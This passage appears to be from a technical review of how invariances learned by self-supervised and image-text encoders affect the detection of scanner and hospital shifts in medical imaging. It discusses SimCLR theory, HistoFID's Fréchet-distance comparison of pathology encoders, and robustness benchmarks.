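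Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, and the temperature τ sets how much differences in similarity matter. The first term on the right falls as the embeddings of the two copies of an image move closer together. It produces augmentation invariance, meaning that the encoder gives an image and an altered copy of it nearly the same embedding. The second term rises when $z_i$ is close to the other vectors in the batch, so it pushes the embeddings of different images apart.

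A batch of two images gives four copies. With τ set to 0.5, a copy that has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 to each of the other two copies has a loss of 0.34. Giving the partners identical vectors lowers the loss to 0.29. Giving all four copies the same vector raises it to 1.10, so the encoder cannot achieve a low loss by ignoring all differences between images.

*Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) proves a general version of this for contrastive losses: replacing the embeddings of an image's altered copies with their average only lowers the loss. DINO's self-distillation loss has a similar effect. It is the cross-entropy between the teacher's and student's outputs, and for a given teacher output it is lowest when the student's output is the same. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation via a Self-Supervised Semantic Bridge* (2026) uses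 this to show that an ideal DINO encoder ignores changes in colour, contrast and style that its training included. According to *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025), the alterations used to train DINOv2 and DINOv3 include crops, flips, colour changes, blur and solarization, which inverts bright pixels.

Making the alterations stronger can improve the embeddings. When Chen and colleagues increased the colour distortion from an eighth of its usual strength to full strength, the accuracy of a linear classifier on SimCLR's embeddings rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. They suspect that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour without learning what they show. Distorting the colours prevents this, but it also teaches the encoder to ignore colour.

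### Why more images may not help

The example of the circles and squares generalizes. Suppose an encoder φ satisfies φ(t(x)) = φ(x) for every image x and every alteration t in some set. The old and new images both come from a distribution P, but a new scanner applies a randomly chosen alteration T from the set to each new image.

If a new image is T(X), where X has the same distribution as the old images and T is a change that the encoder φ ignores completely, then φ(T(X)) = φ(X) and the embeddings have the same distribution in both periods. A test that uses only embeddings, such as MMD, the Fréchet distance or a classifier trained on them, therefore raises an alarm exactly as often as it would if nothing had changed. At a 5% false-alarm rate, its power is also 5%, regardless of the number of images.

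An encoder can ignore even an alteration that depends on the image. If the scanner brightened only the X-rays of large patients, an encoder that ignores brightness would still give the same embeddings.

### Partial invariance and sample size

Real encoders don't ignore alterations completely. Suppose that a new scanner moves the average embedding by 0.1 standard deviations along one direction, and that a test compares the two averages along it. With n images on each side, the expected z-score, the difference divided by its standard error, is

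$$z=0.1\sqrt{n/2}$$

| Images per side | Expected z | Chance of an alarm at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.7 | 11% |
| 500 | 1.6 | 35% |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 89% |

The smaller sample limits the test. With 2,000 reference images and 100 new ones, a hospital's test has an expected z of only 0.98, and even an unlimited reference set would raise it only to 1.0. The hospital must collect more new images to detect the change, and collecting them delays the alarm.

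The calculation assumes that the direction of the shift is known in advance. An MMD test on 32 principal components also picks up random variation along the other 31, so it will often need more images.

### Which layer to use

Much of SimCLR's invariance arises in the projector. Chen and colleagues showed this by training probes, small classifiers that predict from a vector which alteration was applied to an image. For the last three rows below, they added each row's alteration to SimCLR's training.

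| What the probe predicts | Chance | Before projector | After projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

After the projector, the probe could no longer predict how far an image had been rotated, and it could only sometimes detect whether an image was noisy. The vectors before and after the projector both had 2,048 numbers, so a smaller output doesn't explain the lost information. The training loss acts directly on the projector's output, which lets the layer before it keep information that the projector suppresses.

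A shift monitor should therefore use the layer before the projector. This is also standard practice for classification, where Chen and colleagues found that layer more than ten percentage points better than the projector's output. Using this layer may help explain why SimCLR embeddings register scanner changes.

Some of the information that seems to disappear is only harder to extract. *Substance or Style* (2023) found that a network with one wide hidden layer predicted fine-grained alterations from SimCLR's projector output 10.66 percentage points better than a linear probe did. But an MMD test with a fixed kernel can't learn from labelled examples of the alteration as a probe does. It may miss information that a probe can recover if that information has too little effect on the distances between embeddings.

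### The theory of content and style

*Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) analyzes what an encoder would keep if contrastive training worked perfectly. It treats every image as the product of hidden variables, which it divides into content c, the variables that no alteration changes, and style s, the variables that an alteration can change. The developers' choice of alterations determines this division, whatever the variables mean to a radiologist.

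The theorem closest to SimCLR concerns a smooth encoder g that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(x)-g(\tilde x)\rVert^2\right]-H(g(x))$$

for an image x and its altered copy $\tilde x$. The first part pulls the copies together. The second, the entropy H, rewards embeddings that spread out, much as the second term of SimCLR's loss does when there are many other images to compare with. Under the following assumptions, the best possible g contains all the information about content and none about style beyond what content itself reveals:

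- The hidden variables are continuous, with a density that is positive almost everywhere, and a smooth, invertible function turns them into the image.
- The alterations leave content exactly as it was.
- Every style variable has some chance of changing, and can take any value near its present one.
- The embedding has as many dimensions as there are content variables.

The proof first shows that a perfect encoder must give both copies the same embedding. If the embedding depended on any style variable, some alteration would change that variable and make the two embeddings differ. Maximising entropy then forces the encoder to keep all the content, because discarding any would leave the embeddings less spread out. The proof allows content and style to be correlated, and allows content to cause style.

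The theorem implies that a shift test on a perfect encoder's embeddings cannot detect a change in style that leaves the distribution of content the same. But it assumes that the embedding has as many dimensions as there are content variables, which is rarely true in practice. When von Kügelgen and colleagues gave the embedding more dimensions than that, the encoder used the extra ones for some style information, because this increases entropy. An embedding of 2,048 numbers may have many extra dimensions. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and it was an open question whether it extends to methods, such as DINO's relatives, that use the design of their networks to avoid giving every input the same output.

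In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the embeddings explained at least 98% of the variation in content. They explained only 7% of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, but 80% when content influenced style. The higher figure doesn't mean the encoder is better at detecting shift. Suppose older patients usually go to scanner A, and the embedding captures age but nothing about the scanner. A probe could guess the scanner fairly well from age, but if the hospital replaced scanner A and kept the same patients, the embeddings would stay the same.

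Von Kügelgen and colleagues also trained encoders on computer-generated pictures of objects. When training used only colour distortion, the embeddings explained 1% of the variation in background colour and 61% of the variation in the object's position. When it used only large random crops, they explained all of the variation in background colour and 9% of the variation in position. Each encoder had discarded mainly what its own training altered. The paper advises keeping this in mind in medical imaging, where alterations that seem harmless for photographs may change something that matters for a diagnosis.

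### Measurements of newer encoders

In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 encoders, including DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, an image-text encoder similar to CLIP. They compressed, sharpened or resized photographs using various settings, then trained a linear classifier to identify the setting from the embedding. On ImageNet, image-text encoders could exceed 80% accuracy for all three kinds of processing, even though the changes were often invisible to people. Self-supervised encoders generally did worst.

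The same group also tried to identify the camera's manufacturer from nine possibilities. They hid the central 95% of each photograph to limit clues from the scene. Every image-text encoder still exceeded 20% accuracy, against 11% by chance, and some passed 30%, which no self-supervised encoder did. Accuracy was higher without masking, which suggests that some of the apparent camera information came from what people photograph with each camera.

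Camera information also affects the distances between embeddings, which matter more to an MMD test than what a probe can recover. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects or scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one photograph of each pair to search for the other. All 47 encoders found the match less often when the other candidates came from the same type of camera as the query. In a larger collection, 70.0% of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera with one CLIP encoder, and 54.1% with DINOv2.

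To test whether alterations in training caused the difference, researchers trained a CLIP-type encoder with and without colour changes, greyscale conversion and blur like those used for DINOv2. Adding these alterations greatly reduced the traces of image processing, but reduced traces of the camera less consistently. This is better evidence than a comparison of public encoders, which differ in many other ways. SigLIP, however, was trained without heavy alterations and still retains less information about compression than other image-text encoders, so alterations are not the whole explanation.

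DINOv2 mostly responds to image changes as its training would suggest. On 100 ImageNet images, *Align & Invert* (2025) found that DINOv2's embeddings of small image regions changed little under strong blur and loss of resolution. Its training does not usually include rotated images, and *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) found that the similarity between an image and its rotated copy fell faster for DINOv2 than for CLIP, SigLIP or the image encoder of the chatbot model Qwen2.5-VL. The evidence on DINOv3 is less direct. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) presents a DINOv3-based synthetic image detector that withstands blur and downscaling, and suggests invariance inherited from DINOv3 as a plausible reason.

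Among medical encoders, the clearest measurements come from pathology. In *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, Zöllner, Motiwala and colleagues (2026) altered small tiles of colon-tissue images and measured how far each embedding moved, relative to the average distance between unrelated tiles. They tested six pathology encoders and one trained on ImageNet. None was fully invariant to any of the alterations. Colour changes moved the embeddings more than flips and crops did, even though most of the encoders were trained on colour-altered images. Zöllner and colleagues infer that a change of slide scanner could cause a large shift, since scanners differ slightly in colour, but they didn't test real scanner changes.

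A test's power depends on how the distribution of embeddings changes, not on how far each embedding moves. Tissue has no natural "up" on a slide, so flipping every tile moves each embedding but leaves the overall distribution essentially unchanged. No valid test should detect a shift in that case. A colour change that moves every embedding the same small distance in the same direction can be much easier to detect.

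### Keeping the discarded information in separate subspaces

*What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to gain invariance without losing information about the alterations. The encoder feeds several projectors. One learns to ignore all the alterations, and each of the others learns to ignore all but one.

For the projector that stays sensitive to rotation, training pulls together copies of an image that have the same rotation but different colours, and pushes apart copies with different rotations. Every projector uses the encoder's output, so the encoder must retain information about both rotation and colour.

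A linear classifier trained to recognise four rotations of images from 100 ImageNet categories reached 61.1% accuracy with MoCo, an ordinary contrastive method. Accuracy fell to 43.3% when MoCo's training included rotations, but was 65.2% when the encoder was trained with rotations and separate projectors. Accuracy on the 100 object categories changed little, from 81.0% with MoCo to 80.2% with separate projectors. *Seasonal Contrast* (2021) applied the same idea to satellite images, keeping one subspace sensitive to changes over time, and *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applied it to music.

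A shift monitor could test each subspace separately. A difference that appeared only in the colour-sensitive subspace would suggest a change in colour processing rather than in patients. Xiao and colleagues tested classification, not shift detection, so this use is speculative. It would also require training a new encoder, which loses the main convenience of using a frozen public one.

### Combining encoders with different blind spots

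Another option is to use several public encoders that ignore different changes. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (Bhuyan, 2026) tested this with CLIP, DINOv2 and a ResNet-50. The study scored single images instead of running two-sample tests, so its results show which changes each encoder picks up but not how well the encoders would detect a shift between two samples.

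The normal data were CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. For each encoder, Bhuyan trained two diffusion models to estimate how probable an embedding is among normal images. One used the raw embeddings, and the other used embeddings rescaled so that every dimension had the same spread. An image with an improbable embedding counts as unusual.

Two diagnostics, computed from normal images alone, are meant to predict what each encoder will detect. The first, η², is the share of the variation in log-likelihood (the logarithm of the estimated probability density) that lies between object classes:

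$$\eta^2=\frac{SS_{\text{between}}}{SS_{\text{total}}}$$

A high value means that the model's scores reflect differences between kinds of object, which should help with semantic shift. The second measure, Δμ, is the fall in average log-likelihood after adding blur and noise to the images. A low value suggests that the detector will miss such corruptions.

The last three columns of the table give the AUROC for telling normal images from house numbers (SVHN), photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100), and corrupted CIFAR-10 images (CIFAR-10C).

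| Detector | η² | Δμ | House numbers | Other objects | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, rescaled | 0.096 | 282 | 0.977 | 0.841 | 0.907 |
| CLIP, raw | 0.133 | 180 | 0.975 | 0.830 | 0.887 |
| DINOv2, rescaled | 0.243 | 81 | 0.859 | 0.963 | 0.568 |
| DINOv2, raw | 0.154 | 93 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-50, rescaled | 0.109 | 4,171 | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.981 |
| ResNet-50, raw | 0.071 | 691 | 0.737 | 0.697 | 0.926 |
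| All three combined | – | – | 0.951 | 0.942 | 0.963 |

CLIP was best at detecting the global change of domain, from objects to house numbers. DINOv2 was best at detecting the semantic change but barely detected corruptions. All the detectors easily picked out textures and faces, which look very different from CIFAR-10.

Δμ ranked the six models in the same order as their scores on corruptions. This is limited evidence, because the models come from only three encoders and the diagnostic uses the kind of damage it is supposed to predict. The rank correlation between η² and performance on other objects was 0.771, which is not significant at the 5% level with six models. Bhuyan recommends choosing corruptions that match the expected shift, since blur and noise may not represent weather or sensor faults.

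DINOv2's very weak detection of corruptions also depends on how the detector uses the embeddings. With the same encoder, a simpler score based on an image's distance to the nearest normal images reached 0.867 on corruptions. The embeddings therefore contained considerably more evidence of corruption than the diffusion models used.

An encoder with an AUROC of only 0.568 is almost useless for judging one image, but it could still detect the corruption reliably in a two-sample test with many images. If the scores of normal and corrupted images follow bell curves of equal width, this AUROC corresponds to a difference in means of about 0.24 standard deviations. Comparing average scores would then give an expected z of 1.7 with 100 images in each sample and 7.7 with 2,000.

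To combine the encoders, Bhuyan converts each log-likelihood into a p-value by ranking it among those of held-out normal images. The method takes the smaller of each encoder's two p-values, recalibrates it, then takes the smallest across the three encoders. An image therefore counts as unusual if any encoder's recalibrated p-value is low enough.

The combination scored slightly below the best single encoder on each change, but its results varied much less across changes. Its lowest AUROC in the table is 0.942, compared with 0.841 for rescaled CLIP, the best of the six single models. The nearest-neighbour score with CLIP alone never fell below 0.911, so the combination's gain over it is smaller. Removing CLIP from the combination lowered the result on house numbers from 0.951 to 0.829, removing DINOv2 lowered the result on other objects from 0.943 to 0.830, and removing ResNet-50 lowered the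 result on corruptions from 0.961 to 0.834.

Adding encoders requires a stricter threshold, because three independent tests at the 5% level would together raise false alarms on 14% of normal images. When Bhuyan used CIFAR-100 as the normal data, the combination scored only 0.806 on house numbers, while CLIP alone scored 0.903.

A hospital could adapt Δμ to its own shift test before choosing an encoder. It would split its reference images in two, simulate a plausible scanner change in one half, and count how often the test raises an alarm, using samples of the size the hospital expects to collect each week. This needs no labels and would show in advance whether the test would miss a change with that encoder, but only for changes that the staff can simulate.

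## Six pathology encoders measuring the same difference between cohorts

Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of stained tissue mounted on glass slides. The scanned image of each slide is too large for most encoders, so software cuts it into small square tiles. *HistoFID* (Bhat, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) uses six encoders to measure the Fréchet distance between the same two collections of tiles. Only the encoder changes, so the results show how much a measured shift depends on it.

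The first collection is a private archive of 2,119 slides of breast tissue, cut into about 500,000 tiles. Some slides have the standard pink and purple stain, haematoxylin and eosin. Others have immunohistochemical stains, which colour cells that contain a particular protein. The second collection is 100 breast cancer slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive.

Bhat and Lalwani work at Turocrates.ai, whose proprietary codec for compressing pathology images came out best of the four in the paper. The codec plays no part in the comparison of cohorts. Bhat and colleagues say they release the embeddings, but outsiders can't inspect the private slides or run a seventh encoder on them.

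Of the six encoders, Inception-v3 was trained on labeled ImageNet images and CONCH on pathology images with captions. The other four, Phikon-v2, UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath, were trained on pathology tiles with DINOv2, a self-supervised method.

### Dividing by the floor

Estimates of the Fréchet distance are too high on average, because chance differences between the means and covariances of two samples add to it. With N tiles on each side,

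$$\text{average estimate}\approx\mathrm{FD}_\infty+\frac{c}{N}$$

Here FD∞ is the distance that unlimited tiles would give, and the approximation improves as N grows. The constant c depends on the covariance of the embeddings, so it differs between encoders even when N is the same.

To measure this inflation, Bhat and colleagues computed the distance between two halves of the private cohort, with 25,000 tiles in each. They call this distance the floor, and most of it is inflation because the true distance should be close to zero. The floor ranged from 5.9 with Phikon-v2 to 175.2 with Virchow2. Embedding length doesn't explain the range, since Inception-v3 has the longest embedding, at 2,048 numbers, and a floor of 8.5.

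Much of the variation comes from the scale of the embeddings. Multiplying every embedding by 10 would make every Fréchet distance 100 times larger without changing the information in the embeddings. Bhat and colleagues therefore divide each distance by that encoder's floor, which cancels the scale. The raw distances between cohorts in the table are the published floors multiplied by the published ratios.

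| Encoder | Floor | Between cohorts, raw | Between cohorts ÷ floor | Stain change ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 14.7 | 256 | 17.4 | 3.74 |
| Phikon-v2 | 5.9 | 98 | 16.6 | 3.72 |
| Inception-v3 | 8.5 | 139 | 16.3 | 3.34 |
| UNI2-h | 35.9 | 280 | 7.8 | 2.56 |
| Virchow2 | 175.2 | 1,332 | 7.6 | 2.56 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 123.7 | 903 | 7.3 | 2.32 |

By raw distance, Virchow2 responds most to the difference between cohorts and Phikon-v2 least. After the division, Phikon-v2 comes second and Virchow2 fifth.

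Dividing each encoder's distance by its floor reduced the spread between encoders (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) from 0.99 to 0.42 for the comparison between cohorts. Within the private cohort, the spread fell from 1.19 to 0.13, but this drop is nearly guaranteed because the distance and the floor both measure the same inflation there. Subtracting the floor instead of dividing by it reduced the spread by only 2 to 3%.

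### Two groups of encoders

Most of the remaining spread is between two groups of encoders. The difference between cohorts was 16 to 17 times the floor with CONCH, Phikon-v2 and Inception-v3, and 7 to 8 times the floor with UNI2-h, Virchow2 and Prov-GigaPath. Bhat and colleagues call the first group sensitive and the second invariant, and recommend a sensitive encoder for detecting scanner or cohort drift.

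Inception-v3 was not trained on pathology images, yet its ratio is more than twice that of three large pathology encoders. Training on pathology therefore doesn't by itself make an encoder more sensitive to shift. Roschewitz and colleagues found something similar with X-rays and mammograms, where an ImageNet encoder did as well as medical ones.

Bhat and colleagues attribute the grouping to a combination of feature scale, the breadth of the training data and the strength of the alterations used in training. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, since by their count Phikon-v2 trained on 460 million tiles and UNI2-h on about 100 million. Phikon-v2's training data also included TCGA, which may have affected its results in this comparison.

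The size of the ratio depends on the number of tiles. If the floor is c/N, the expected ratio is

$$r_N\approx 1+\frac{N\cdot\mathrm{FD}_\infty}{c}$$

For the same shift in the images, CONCH's ratio of 17.4 at 25,000 tiles would fall to about 2.6 at 2,500 tiles and rise to about 165 at 250,000. Prov-GigaPath's ratio of 7.3 would fall to 1.6 at the smaller size and rise to 64 at the larger. A laboratory that collects 2,500 tiles a week can't use the published ratios as thresholds, and would have to measure its own floor with 2,500 tiles.

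A higher ratio doesn't guarantee a more powerful test either. Power depends on how much the distance varies by chance when nothing has changed, and the paper reports only one floor per encoder, without its variation. If the floor varied by only a few per cent between random splits, ratios of 7 and 17 would both be overwhelming evidence of a shift. The difference between the groups would then matter only for much fainter shifts or smaller samples, which the cohort comparison did not include.

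It is also unclear what the encoders responded to, because the cohorts differ in tissue, in the mix of stains and probably in scanners. Bhat and colleagues conclude that colour is only part of the difference, since standard methods for matching the colours of stained images barely reduced the distance and sometimes increased it. Their separate stain experiment isolates the effect of stain better because it changed the stain on the same tiles. It produced the same two groups, but with a smaller gap between them.

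With five of the six encoders, including two from the sensitive group, synthetic tissue images from the generator CytoSyn were closer to the real images than those from PixCell. PixCell's were closer only with Inception-v3. These results don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the grouping also decides which generator looks more realistic. The size of the difference did vary by encoder. PixCell's ratio was 2.52 and CytoSyn's 1.42 with CONCH, but they were 2.97 and 2.89 with Phikon-v2.

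### Noise, blur and rotation

Bhat and colleagues also applied 25 alterations to 1,000 tiles and measured the distance between the original and altered versions. They rescaled each encoder's distances so that its smallest became 0 and its largest became 1. The table gives six of the alterations.

| Alteration | CONCH | Phikon-v2 | Inception-v3 | UNI2-h | Virchow2 | Prov-GigaPath |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
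| 90° rotation | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Horizontal flip | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Hue | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Blur | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| JPEG compression | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The paper's text describes noise as the most disruptive alteration for every encoder, but compression was the most disruptive for Prov-GigaPath. The scores show which changes affect a given encoder most, but they can't be used to rank the encoders, because a score of 1 may mean a large distance for one encoder and a small one for another.

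The scores for blur do not follow the division between the two groups. All four DINOv2 encoders score 0.13 or less, while CONCH scores 0.22 and Inception-v3 scores 0.42. The theory of learned invariance predicts the low DINOv2 scores, because blur is one of the alterations used in standard DINOv2 training. A laboratory worried about a scanner losing focus would have reason to test Inception-v3 before Phikon-v2, although both belong to the sensitive group.

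Hue scores are low for every encoder, but they depend on how strong a hue change the experimenters chose and how damaging the noise was. An encoder with a low score could still detect a new scanner's colours.

Bhat and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a tile and its rotated copy. It was 0.98 for CONCH, 0.95 for Virchow2, 0.92 for Prov-GigaPath, 0.85 for Inception-v3, 0.73 for UNI2-h and 0.72 for Phikon-v2. UNI2-h and Virchow2 are both in the invariant group, but their similarities differ widely, so invariance to rotation and invariance to cohort are separate properties. Training probably accounts for some of the variation. *Are the Latent Representations of Foundation Models for Pathology Invariant to Rotation?* (Elphick, Turajlic and Yang, 2024) compared twelve pathology encoders and found significantly greater invariance in those whose training had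 included rotations.

Bhat and colleagues observe that a cosine of 0.92 still went with a large Fréchet distance, and they treat the distance as the stricter measure of invariance. The small sample could also explain the large distance. Rotating every tile, like flipping it, should leave the overall distribution almost unchanged. But if an encoder isn't invariant to rotation, 1,000 rotated tiles act partly like a fresh sample of 1,000 tiles. By the bias formula, two independent samples of that size would differ by roughly 25 times the floor for samples of 25,000. The rotated tiles aren't independent of the originals, so the inflation is smaller than that, but it could make up much of the rotation score.

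### How tissue is distributed among slides

A distance computed on pooled tiles ignores which slide each tile came from. Suppose one set of ten slides has five with only tumour and five with only normal tissue, while every slide in a second set of ten is half tumour and half normal tissue. The pooled tiles are the same in both sets, so no test on them can find a difference.

Bhat and colleagues built two cohorts of this kind from TCGA tiles. They then used CHIEF, a network that combines the embeddings of a slide's tiles into one vector. The Fréchet distance between the cohorts was 0.026 for the pooled tiles and 8.36 for the slide vectors. With Prov-GigaPath's own slide-level network, both distances were 2.11. Bhat and colleagues suggest that this network did not detect the change because it needs the true position of each tile, which the artificial slides lacked.

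The paper describes CHIEF's result as a 320-fold increase, but this factor has little meaning. The two distances come from different embedding spaces, and the paper's main argument is that such raw distances aren't comparable. The paper also gives no floor for slide vectors in this experiment. Still, CHIEF's slide vectors probably detect the change, which the pooled distance necessarily misses.

The slide-level distance between the private cohort and TCGA was 332 times the floor with CHIEF and 42 times with Prov-GigaPath, far above the tile-level ratios. However, TCGA supplied only 100 slides, and half the private cohort is about a thousand. If the floor used more slides than the comparison did, that alone would have raised the ratios.

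### Hospital signatures

HistoFID can't isolate the effect of the hospital or scanner, but other researchers have tested directly whether pathology embeddings retain information about them. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) took 2,000 TCGA tiles from five medical centres and trained a simple classifier to identify the centre from a tile's embedding. Accuracy ranged from about 93% to 99% across ten public encoders. For Phikon-v2, it was 99.3% for the centre but only 83% for the cancer type.

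When a nearest-neighbour classifier using Phikon-v2 embeddings got a tile's cancer type wrong, over 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre as the tile. If hospitals had no influence, about 20% of misleading neighbours would have.

This work led to PathoROB, a benchmark that Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. It covers 28 biological classes from 34 medical centres, and all 20 encoders they tested had robustness deficits. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work, reports that the embeddings identified the source hospital with 88 to 98% accuracy.

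The benchmark's main measure, the robustness index, examines the nearest neighbours of each tile. It counts neighbours with the same biological class from another hospital (SO) and neighbours with another class from the same hospital (OS):

$$\mathrm{RI}=\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{SO}_i}{\sum_i(\mathrm{SO}_i+\mathrm{OS}_i)}$$

Suppose a tumour tile from hospital A has eleven nearest neighbours: seven tumour tiles from A, one tumour tile from B and three normal tiles from A. The seven don't count, because either the tumour or the hospital could explain why they are close. That leaves one SO and three OS neighbours, so an index based on this tile alone would be 0.25. A low index means closeness depends more on the hospital than on biology.

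Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) point out in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* that many tiles have no informative neighbours at all. On Camelyon, a set of lymph-node tiles from five Dutch hospitals, only 10 to 46% of tiles contributed to the index, depending on the encoder. They propose a margin that covers every tile. It searches as far as necessary to find the five nearest neighbours of each type, takes the average distances $d^{SO}$ and $d^{OS}$, and computes

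$$\frac{d^{OS}-d^{SO}}{d^{OS}+d^{SO}}$$

A margin of 0.20 means that a tile is 1.5 times as far from tiles of another class at the same hospital as from tiles of its own class at other hospitals. A negative margin means that the hospital affects these distances more than the class does. The table lists the Camelyon results next to the ratios from HistoFID.

| Encoder | Between cohorts ÷ floor | Accuracy of identifying hospital | Robustness index | Median margin |
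|---|---|---|---|---|
| CONCH | 17.4 | 0.954 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Phikon-v2 | 16.6 | 0.999 | 0.02 | −0.21 |
| UNI2-h | 7.8 | 0.986 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Virchow2 | 7.6 | 0.957 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 7.3 | 0.990 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

CONCH and Phikon-v2 are both in the sensitive group, but CONCH has the same median margin as Virchow2, from the invariant group, and Phikon-v2 is far below both. If hospital signatures explained the sensitive group's high ratios, CONCH and Phikon-v2 should have similar margins. The margin compares the influence of the hospital with that of tumour status, while HistoFID's ratio compares a mixture of tissue, stain and scanner differences with sampling noise. The advice to use any encoder from the sensitive group to detect scanner drift is therefore well supported for Phikon-v2 but not for CONCH.

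Embeddings from general encoders also contain information about the source hospital. Grisi and colleagues identified the hospital with 0.912 accuracy using DINOv2, which was trained on everyday photographs. The lowest accuracy among the 20 pathology encoders was about the same.

### Scanner signatures

A hospital's signature can come from its scanner, its staining or its patients. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, plotted Phikon-v2's embeddings of the Camelyon tiles along their two main directions of variation. Three of the five hospitals used the same model of scanner, and their tiles formed a single cloud. The other two hospitals used different scanners, and each hospital's tiles formed a separate cloud. The scanner seems to dominate, but the embeddings must also contain other information about the hospital, because all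 five hospitals can be identified almost perfectly.

In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned the same 384 breast cancer slides on five devices, so staining and patients could not explain differences between scanners. They embedded the images with 13 pathology encoders and an ImageNet ResNet-50. Most of the encoders' embeddings differed markedly by scanner, and no encoder was reliably robust to the change. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) also found scanner bias, using a multi-scanner dataset.

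Encoders that had also learned from text, such as CONCH, seemed more robust, which is further evidence against choosing CONCH to monitor scanners. In contrast, Ramos and colleagues found that image-text encoders retained the most information about cameras and image processing in photographs, so results from photographs may not carry over to pathology.

The effect of more training data on robustness is uncertain. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a correlation of 0.692 between the amount of training data and robustness across the 20 encoders in PathoROB, but Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relation between robustness and data, model size or release date.

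### White blood cells

An encoder's performance on blood-cell images from one source can be a poor predictor of its performance on images from another. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* tested 15 frozen encoders on images of white blood cells from four public datasets, which differ in laboratory, preparation and imaging device. For each encoder, it trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of one dataset to recognise five cell types. The classifiers' macro-F1, a score that combines precision and sensitivity and gives every cell type equal weight, ranged from 0.98 to 0.997 on held-out images from the same dataset.

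The paper reports that this score fell by 34 to 72% on the other three datasets, though its detailed results range from 29 to 75%. The blood-cell encoder DinoBloom-L ranked first on the original dataset but tenth on MLL23, a dataset from a Munich laboratory, with a score of 0.552. RedDino, an encoder for red blood cells, scored highest there, at 0.704. DinoBloom's training data had included MLL23, so unfamiliar images can't explain its fall. The classifiers also became overconfident, with the average gap between their confidence and accuracy rising from 0.004 to 0.35.

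A linear classifier identified the source of an image with at least 99% accuracy for all 11 encoders in this part of the study, using equal numbers of each cell type from every dataset. Accuracy averaged 99% even within a single cell type. It was lower for identifying cell type, ranging from 78 to 97%. The paper calls the source the scanner, but the datasets also differ in staining and preparation, so the classifier may have relied on any of these.

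The main measurable change between datasets was a shift in the average embedding, which MMD and the Fréchet distance can both detect. Artificial stain and colour changes did not reproduce the failure. DinoBloom's embeddings were robust to them, yet its classifier confused most lymphocytes in MLL23 with another cell type. A hospital that chooses a monitoring encoder by simulating colour changes may therefore misjudge how the encoder responds to a real scanner.

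### Useful to a monitor, harmful to a classifier

Hospital and scanner signatures make a change of source easy to detect. Suppose a classifier can tell tiles from the old and new sources apart with 90% accuracy. On 12 held-out tiles from different slides, it would usually get at least 10 right, which guessing would achieve only about 2% of the time. All the encoders Grisi and colleagues tested identified hospitals at least this accurately, so the choice of encoder may matter little when the hospital changes abruptly. It should matter more when only a small share of the slides comes from a new scanner.

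The same signatures can mislead a diagnostic classifier. If one hospital contributes mostly malignant tiles to the training data and another mostly normal ones, the classifier can lower its training error by recognising the hospital. BIFOLD describes a model that confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile as normal because the tile came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue. Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on a series of datasets in which the hospital predicted the diagnosis increasingly well. Classifiers built on encoders with higher median margins lost less performance, with a rank correlation of 0.88 on Camelyon. For hospitals absent from the training data, the correlation was 0.64.

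A new scanner can also cause errors in a classifier that hasn't learned such a shortcut, because it moves the embeddings relative to the classifier's decision boundary. In the experiment by Thiringer and colleagues, AUROC stayed largely similar across scanners but the predicted probabilities shifted. If a new scanner lowers every probability by 0.1, the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but a cancer that scored 0.55 now scores 0.45 and falls below a threshold of 0.5. So an alarm about a new scanner can be worth investigating even when AUROC hasn't changed.

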